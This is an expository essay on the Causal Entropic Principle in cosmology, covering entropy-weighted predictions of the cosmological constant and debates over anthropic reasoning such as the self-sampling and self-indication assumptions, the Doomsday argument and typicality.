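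Dark matter is a more awkward case, because if its particles decay, they would produce an ordinary kind of entropy and could do so while the diamond is large. Cline and colleagues find that the decays would add the most entropy if the particles' average lifetime were t_Λ/4.7, or 3.6 billion years in our universe. The decays would produce more entropy than starlight if the particle's mass, divided by the number of units of entropy per decay, were below about 1 keV. A 1 MeV particle would therefore need to produce more than about 1,000 units. This is possible, because an electron released in the decay can lose its energy to the surrounding gas and produce 10,000 units or more.

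Dark matter annihilation could produce just as much entropy. Maor and colleagues estimate that if all the dark matter in a galaxy cluster annihilated, electrons spiralling in the cluster's magnetic field would emit at least 3 × 10^82 photons. The causal diamond contains about a million clusters, so the total would be about 300 times the entropy from stars.

Cline and colleagues see a possible test in the principle's implication that any major new source of entropy astronomers discover should act on roughly the timescale of the present age of the universe. They also recognise a problem for the principle. If universes much like ours could produce far more entropy through the decay of their dark matter, ours would be an unlikely place to find ourselves. The low-energy photons from such decays have no obvious use to an observer, but the principle counts them because it makes no assumptions about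 what observers need.

### Observers in the far future

Mersini-Houghton and Adams object to the way anthropic arguments treat time. A universe with a positive cosmological constant ends as nearly empty space at a fixed temperature, where no engine can run. Observers exist for only a limited period, so a moment picked at random from the universe's infinite lifetime would contain none. If ρ_Λ is exactly zero, entropy can keep growing, so they conclude that anthropic reasoning predicts zero. They apply the same criticism to the Causal Entropic Principle, because it spreads a finite amount of entropy over an infinite time.

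The principle, however, concerns what a typical observation finds, so the length of the empty era is irrelevant because nobody makes observations then. The calculation also accounts for the loss of matter across the horizon, since that loss makes large values of ρ_Λ improbable.

In Salem's version of the diamond, the probability density becomes infinite at exactly zero vacuum energy, although the total probability of nearby values stays finite. This would be a serious problem if observers could live in a vacuum with no energy. The prediction therefore depends on Salem's answer that such vacua should be supersymmetric and that observers seemingly cannot arise in them. A supersymmetric vacuum has an exact symmetry between two classes of particles that is absent from our universe.

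The principle also depends on dark energy being constant. The causal diamond is finite only because the expansion keeps accelerating, and if dark energy faded away, the horizon that forms the diamond's upper boundary might never exist. In 2012 Bousso considered any departure from a constant "highly unlikely", because models with varying dark energy add finely tuned parameters without explaining why the total is so small. This argument is based on simplicity, and measurements of the expansion could overturn it.

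### Predicting the constant without entropy

Many of these difficulties come from counting entropy, but Bousso and colleagues acknowledged that the prediction of ρ_Λ hardly depends on it. Salem's galaxy count supports this for positive values. In the causal diamond with its lower boundary, about 11% of observers who measure a positive cosmological constant would find one larger than ours, which is an acceptable fit.

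Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues went further in 2011 by dropping both the entropy weighting and the lower boundary. They use the causal patch, which is everything that can influence the late end of a worldline, and count the matter inside it at t_obs, the time when observers live. In flat space, the probability per logarithmic interval of t_Λ is proportional to 1/t_Λ, with an extra factor of exp(-3t_obs/t_Λ) when t_Λ is shorter than t_obs. The probability therefore peaks where t_Λ is about equal to t_obs, as in Bousso and Harnik's answer to the "why now" problem. The number of observers per unit of matter could change this only if it rose steeply when vacuum energy disrupted structures earlier, which Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues call "preposterous". Dropping the lower boundary causes no problem with reheating, because they no longer count entropy.

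One drawback is that t_obs becomes an input, taken from the age of our universe rather than from the physics of stars. The patch also does not address negative cosmological constants, which the 2011 paper leaves for separate treatment.

### From our universe to the whole landscape

Neither approach explains why observers live so late, at around 10^61 Planck times. Bousso and Harnik had addressed this question in *The Entropic Landscape*, applying the entropy weight to vacua in general, not just those like ours.

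One step in the argument is a limit on how much entropy matter can produce. At time t, the density of matter is roughly 1/t² in Planck units. If all of it turns into radiation, with the quanta packed as tightly as possible without overlapping, the energy density is about 1/λ⁴, where λ is the wavelength, so λ is about √t. Each quantum has an energy of about 1/√t, so a unit of mass can yield at most about √t quanta. Matter can therefore support more complexity at later times.

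The 2011 paper uses this limit to argue that observers should become more common in vacua where they appear later. It assumes that the fraction of vacua with observers at time t_obs, multiplied by the number of observers per unit of matter, grows faster than linearly with t_obs. Later times are then more probable, until the landscape runs out of vacua with a small enough cosmological constant. If N vacua can both form and contain observers, the smallest positive ρ_Λ among them is about 1/N, so the longest t_Λ is about √N. The observed ρ_Λ then implies that N is about 10^123.

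On this account, the universe is large and old because the landscape has many vacua. But the entropy limit provides only the square root of the growth that the argument needs. The rest has to come from the fraction of vacua with observers, which the paper does not model. No one has an independent count of vacua with observers to compare with 10^123. The crude estimate of 10^500 is for all vacua, with or without observers.

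## What kind of reasoning about observers this is

Whether we can legitimately weight vacua by the number of observations made in them depends on what else exists and on how an observer should reason about being one among many.

### Two rules for counting observers

In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two rules:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the observers that actually exist.
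- The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of all the observers that might have existed. This favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain.

Bostrom defends SSA and rejects SIA. SSA requires a reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. In a stronger version of SSA, which Page (2007) quotes in *Typicality Defended*, the sample consists of moments of observation instead of whole observers. The Causal Entropic Principle counts observations, so it is closer to this version.

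A simple case shows where the two rules differ. Suppose vacuum A has a prior of 0.9 and a ΔS of 1, while vacuum B has a prior of 0.1 and a ΔS of 100. Suppose also that ΔS is exactly the number of observers. Someone who has not yet measured anything should then assign these probabilities to being in each vacuum:

| What exists | Rule | Vacuum A | Vacuum B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two | SIA | 8% | 92% |
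| Only one of the two | SSA | 90% | 10% |
| Both, with nine regions of A for each region of B | Either | 8% | 92% |

SIA multiplies each prior by the number of observers, which gives 0.9 for A and 10 for B, so the probability of B is 92%. Under SSA, learning that you exist doesn't change the priors, because somebody exists under either hypothesis. If both vacua exist, there are 100 observers in B for every nine in A, so an observer chosen at random from all of them also has a 92% chance of being in B.

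The principle uses the 8% and 92% figures, so it requires either SIA or a reality that contains all the vacua. If only one vacuum exists and SSA is correct, a vacuum's weight depends only on whether it has any observers, not on how many. This is Weinberg's yes-or-no weight, which makes the observed cosmological constant improbable.

Bousso and colleagues do not say which rule they are using. Their first conjecture is that the universe consists of one causal diamond. Taken literally, this means that only one vacuum's observers exist, so weighting by ΔS requires SIA. But they also allow that our vacuum may be "a branch in the wavefunction". In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch, so all the diamonds exist, although nobody can see more than one. SSA then gives the right weights if branches count in proportion to their quantum probabilities.

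Bousso's own explanation from the same year is closer to SSA. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, 2007) takes the probability of observing a value to be proportional to the number of observations of it in the multiverse. This doesn't require SIA, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that regions outside the diamond are not part of spacetime. The branch reading is the most consistent of the three because it keeps both the single diamond and a population to sample from.

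### Aaronson's reading

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *The array size of the universe* (2008), calls the proposal a "Causal-Patch Self-Indication Assumption". On this reading, a universe's probability increases in proportion to the number of observers inside one causal patch. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in a comment that the post might have confused this rule with another, and Aaronson agreed and corrected it.

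When SIA is applied to whole universes, it strongly favours infinite ones before any astronomical evidence is considered, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for rejecting it. When it is applied only within a causal patch, it favours a cosmological constant close to zero. The flat prior favours larger values, and the two effects cancel if the number of observers is proportional to 1/ρ_Λ. Aaronson had reached the same result years earlier and found that it gave no prediction.

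The limited lifetime of stars breaks the tie. Aaronson estimates that for small ρ_Λ the number of observers grows only as 1/√ρ_Λ, because a larger patch contains more matter but its stars last no longer. The estimate omits the diamond's lower light cone, which makes ΔS level off at small ρ_Λ. With the cone included, reducing a small ρ_Λ by a factor of 100 makes it 100 times less probable per logarithmic interval, compared with ten times in Aaronson's estimate. Very small values are unlikely either way, so the omission does not undermine the explanation.

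One of Aaronson's two doubts about the proposal is why causal contact should matter for counting. If two civilisations both exist, it seems irrelevant whether they could ever exchange a signal. The answer from black hole physics is that it may make no sense to assign a quantum state to anything larger than a causal patch. Aaronson replies in the comments that this comes down to "faith in holography", the hope that a quantum theory of gravity will eventually justify the restriction. His reply seems fair, although he concedes in the same comment that counting all the observers in the universe is impossible in practice, because nobody knows how large the whole universe is.

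The other doubt is whether so few data can test such explanations. Aaronson uses an idea from learning theory: a set of hypotheses "shatters" some data points if, for each pattern those points could have shown, the set contains a hypothesis that fits. A good fit is then no evidence for the hypothesis that fits. Cosmology has only a handful of measurable parameters, and physicists can choose among many anthropic explanations, so Aaronson wants a successful prediction of a parameter that nobody has measured yet. The principle has not made such a prediction for the cosmological constant, because astronomers measured the constant years before Bousso proposed the principle.

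### The Doomsday argument

Yudkowsky also commented that a surprising advance prediction based on SIA would be very welcome, because SIA cancels the Doomsday argument. The Doomsday argument applies SSA to your position in the sequence of all human births. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half in the first case and one in 2,000 in the second. Your position therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, and so favours an earlier end to humanity.

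SIA favours the larger total by the same factor, because that total includes 1,000 times as many people. According to *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, the two factors cancel precisely, so anyone who accepts SIA keeps their original probability of extinction.

The success of the Causal Entropic Principle would provide little evidence in the dispute between SSA and SIA. The result was not predicted in advance, and if all the vacua exist, SSA and SIA give the same weights. Only someone who believed that a single causal diamond exists, with no other branches, could treat the result as evidence for SIA.

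### Early observers and late ones

The economist Robin Hanson, who had drawn Aaronson's attention to the proposal, begins his post *Anthropic Breakthrough* with a simple reading of it, in which the chance that a small volume of spacetime contains an observer is proportional to the entropy produced there. He points out that this ignores future civilisations, which might use entropy far more efficiently than we do. If they greatly outnumber us, entropy production today is a poor guide to where most observers are. Hanson therefore asks whether the principle predicts only what early observers like us will see.

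The post also discusses why the whole connected region should matter. One possibility is that observers can arise from scratch only where causal influences have passed back and forth across a large region. If so, life on Earth depended on more than conditions near the Sun. Bousso and colleagues make no such claim about the origin of life. They use the region only to decide which observations to count.

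In the comments on Aaronson's post, Hanson accepts entropy as a stand-in for observers but objects that the causal patch gives very little weight to entropy produced very early or very late. Aaronson agrees, and adds that the calculation already assumes a larger universe, since it counts a galaxy at early times and drops it once it has crossed the horizon. The physicist Sean Carroll objects instead to using entropy as the stand-in. He argues that black holes produce most of it, so typical observers should live in the far future, in the faint radiation around giant black holes.

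Hanson replies to Carroll that the principle may predict only where the first observers appear. This would deal with both black holes and efficient civilisations, but it assumes that we are typical of early observers, a narrower reference class than all observers. Bousso and colleagues do not make this assumption. Without the restriction to early observers, the number of late observers could matter a great deal, as a calculation from 2006 shows.

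### The choice of weight

In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, Starkman and Trotta (2006) weight universes by the maximum number of observations their inhabitants could ever make. They assume civilisations are so rare that each can gather energy without competition. Each civilisation collects all the energy it can before cosmic expansion carries the rest out of reach, then waits for the universe to cool, because observations need less energy in colder surroundings. The cosmological horizon sets a minimum temperature, proportional to √ρ_Λ, so the maximum number of observations is the collected energy divided by this temperature.

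A small cosmological constant helps twice, because more energy is within reach and the minimum temperature is lower. Each effect contributes a factor of 1/√ρ_Λ, so for small ρ_Λ the number of observations is proportional to 1/ρ_Λ. This cancels the flat prior and makes every tenfold interval of small values equally probable. In a landscape of 10^500 vacua, Starkman and Trotta expect the smallest positive value to be about 10^377 times smaller than ours, so nearly all the probability lies below our value:

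| Age of the universe when observers start collecting energy | Probability of a ρ_Λ at least as large as ours |
|---|---|
| A tenth of its present age | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Its present age | 9 × 10^-6 |
| Ten times its present age | 4 × 10^-12 |

Starkman and Trotta argue that their weight is no worse than counting galaxies, though they do not claim it is correct. They also argue that the two weights give completely different answers, and that neither particle physics nor probability theory selects one. If civilisations are common, the result also depends on whether they share energy or fight over it, which nobody can predict. The paper cites Bousso's 2006 proposal as another possible weight.

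Trotta and Starkman express the same problem in terms of reference classes in a companion paper, *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* They ask whether future generations count as separate observers, or whether a whole civilisation counts as one. Each choice of reference class weights universes differently. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, found that the choice makes no substantive difference if the class is large enough. But their examples concern the Doomsday argument and life on other planets, not the weighting of vacua with different physics.

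The two conjectures behind the Causal Entropic Principle answer part of this criticism. The first gives a reason from fundamental physics for counting within one causal region, the kind of motivation Starkman and Trotta say is missing. But their calculation already includes only the energy that one civilisation can reach, so restricting the count to a causal region does not by itself exclude their way of weighting universes.

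The second conjecture does not clearly exclude it either. Energy divided by temperature is an entropy, so Starkman and Trotta's weight is what ΔS would become if a civilisation managed the energy as carefully as possible. The minimum temperature in our universe corresponds to roughly 2 × 10^-34 eV, compared with 20 meV for interstellar dust. A civilisation that waited for the universe to cool could produce about 10^32 times as much entropy from the same energy, so saving even a tiny fraction of that energy would eventually produce more entropy than starlight does. Bousso and colleagues assume that nobody does this when they estimate ΔS.

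They could reply, as they do for evaporating black holes, that a typical diamond is empty by the time the background radiation becomes that cold, after about a trillion years. But a diamond centred on the civilisation would still contain it, so the answer again depends on the choice of worldlines.

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang suggest choosing a measure by elimination, judging each candidate as they would any other theory. It should be simple, general, well defined and consistent with observation. For example, they rule out the proper time measure, which counts every observation made before a chosen time and then lets that time go to infinity. The multiverse grows so fast that new bubbles always vastly outnumber old ones. For each bubble that has reached 13.7 billion years, there are about exp(10^60) that have reached only 13 billion, so observers living as late as we do would be extremely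 rare.

Physicists can reject bad measures by elimination without a fundamental theory. They would also reject Starkman and Trotta's weight this way, because it gives the measured cosmological constant a tiny probability. But if they use the measured constant to choose a weight, they cannot also count it as a successful prediction of that weight, so support would have to come from other parameters.

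### Are we typical?

Every weight discussed so far assumes that we are typical of the observers it counts. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, call one version of this assumption the selection fallacy. They imagine one theory that predicts a huge population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere and another that predicts none. If the first theory were true, humans would be atypical, but it would be absurd to reject the theory for that reason without looking at Jupiter.

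Hartle and Srednicki argue that it is a mistake to multiply the theory's probability by H/(H + J), the share of humans among H humans and J jovians. This would be right if somebody had picked one intelligent being at random and found a human, but nobody did. SSA produces exactly this factor if the reference class includes jovians. SIA removes it by multiplying by H + J, so in this example it gives the same result as Hartle and Srednicki's argument.

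Their alternative is to ask how likely it is, under a given theory, that our data exist at least once. In a large enough multiverse, many different theories make this nearly certain, so our data cannot distinguish between them. If the landscape produces even one region with our cosmological constant, measuring that value would not be evidence against the landscape, however rare such regions were.

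Page replies that a theory's probabilities for all possible observations must add up to one. Suppose one region contains an observer who sees result 1, and 999 regions each contain an observer who sees result 2. Each result is certain to be seen by someone, so the probabilities that they are seen add up to two. But a given observer sees only one of them, and Page assigns probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999. Page agrees that no physical process selects us; the calculation only treats our observation as if it were chosen at random. Page also agrees that a theory under which we are atypical may still be favored if its prior probability is high enough.

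Bousso, Freivogel and Yang apply the point to ordinary experiments. Suppose a theory gives some result a probability of one in a million, and we observe it. Normally this would count heavily against the theory. But if a billion laboratories across the universe do the same experiment, at least one will almost certainly get that result. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, we could not reject the theory without knowing how many laboratories exist.

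This is a strong argument that science needs some assumption of typicality, but it does not identify the right reference class. Laboratories that do the same experiment form an obvious class, but humans and jovians may not. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) draws a similar distinction. It accepts typicality assumptions that pass empirical consistency checks, such as the assumption that repeated measurements are representative. It finds the assumptions in multiverse arguments, where we have only one cosmological constant to observe, less well founded and at risk of circularity.

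Hartle and Srednicki's position does not rule out the Causal Entropic Principle. They do not object to a clearly stated guess that the number of observers is proportional to the number of galaxies, baryons or a similar proxy, and they allow physicists to test different measures as hypotheses with explicit priors. ΔS could be such a proxy. In *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology*, Azhar (2015) uses an example about dark matter to show that assumptions about typicality can change predictions dramatically, and similarly concludes that physicists should state them explicitly.

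Maor, Krauss and Starkman (2007), in *Anthropics and Myopics*, criticise the entropy proxy. The proxy avoids assumptions about galaxies and chemistry, but it still assumes that everywhere life's use of free energy follows the entropy from stars. They compare us to a scientist in a mountain village in New Guinea a thousand years ago who has never met an outsider and concludes that all people come from the village.

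They express the problem as a formula. Let α be the fraction of life that resembles us, β the probability that such life finds a small cosmological constant, and γ the same probability for all other life. The probability that life in general finds a small constant is then

αβ + (1 − α)γ

Anthropic arguments are meant to show that β is close to one, but α and γ are unknown. Maor, Krauss and Starkman conclude that the observed value is improbable over most of the possible range of α and γ, but this depends on treating every order of magnitude as equally likely. If β is one and even a tenth of all life resembles us, the probability is at least 10%, which is too high to count as a failure. Their more basic objection is still valid, because α cannot be estimated from one example of life. The principle in effect uses ΔS to estimate the combined total for all kinds of life, and nobody can check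 that estimate against life unlike ours.

### Causal entropic forces

*Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), a later paper by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, has a similar name but a different subject. They model intelligent behaviour with a hypothetical force that drives a system towards states with more possible future paths. They cite the Causal Entropic Principle as a case in which cosmologists use entropy as a proxy for where observers are.

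The Causal Entropic Principle and Wissner-Gross and Freer's force do not support each other. The principle compares universes by the total entropy that matter actually produces in them, mostly in dust, which has no intelligence. It does not require anything to act to increase that total. The force depends on the variety of paths that a single system could take, whether or not other universes exist. The force could reproduce intelligent behaviour perfectly even if the number of observers in a universe had nothing to do with its starlight, and the principle could predict the cosmological constant exactly even if intelligent beings did not act to keep their options open.
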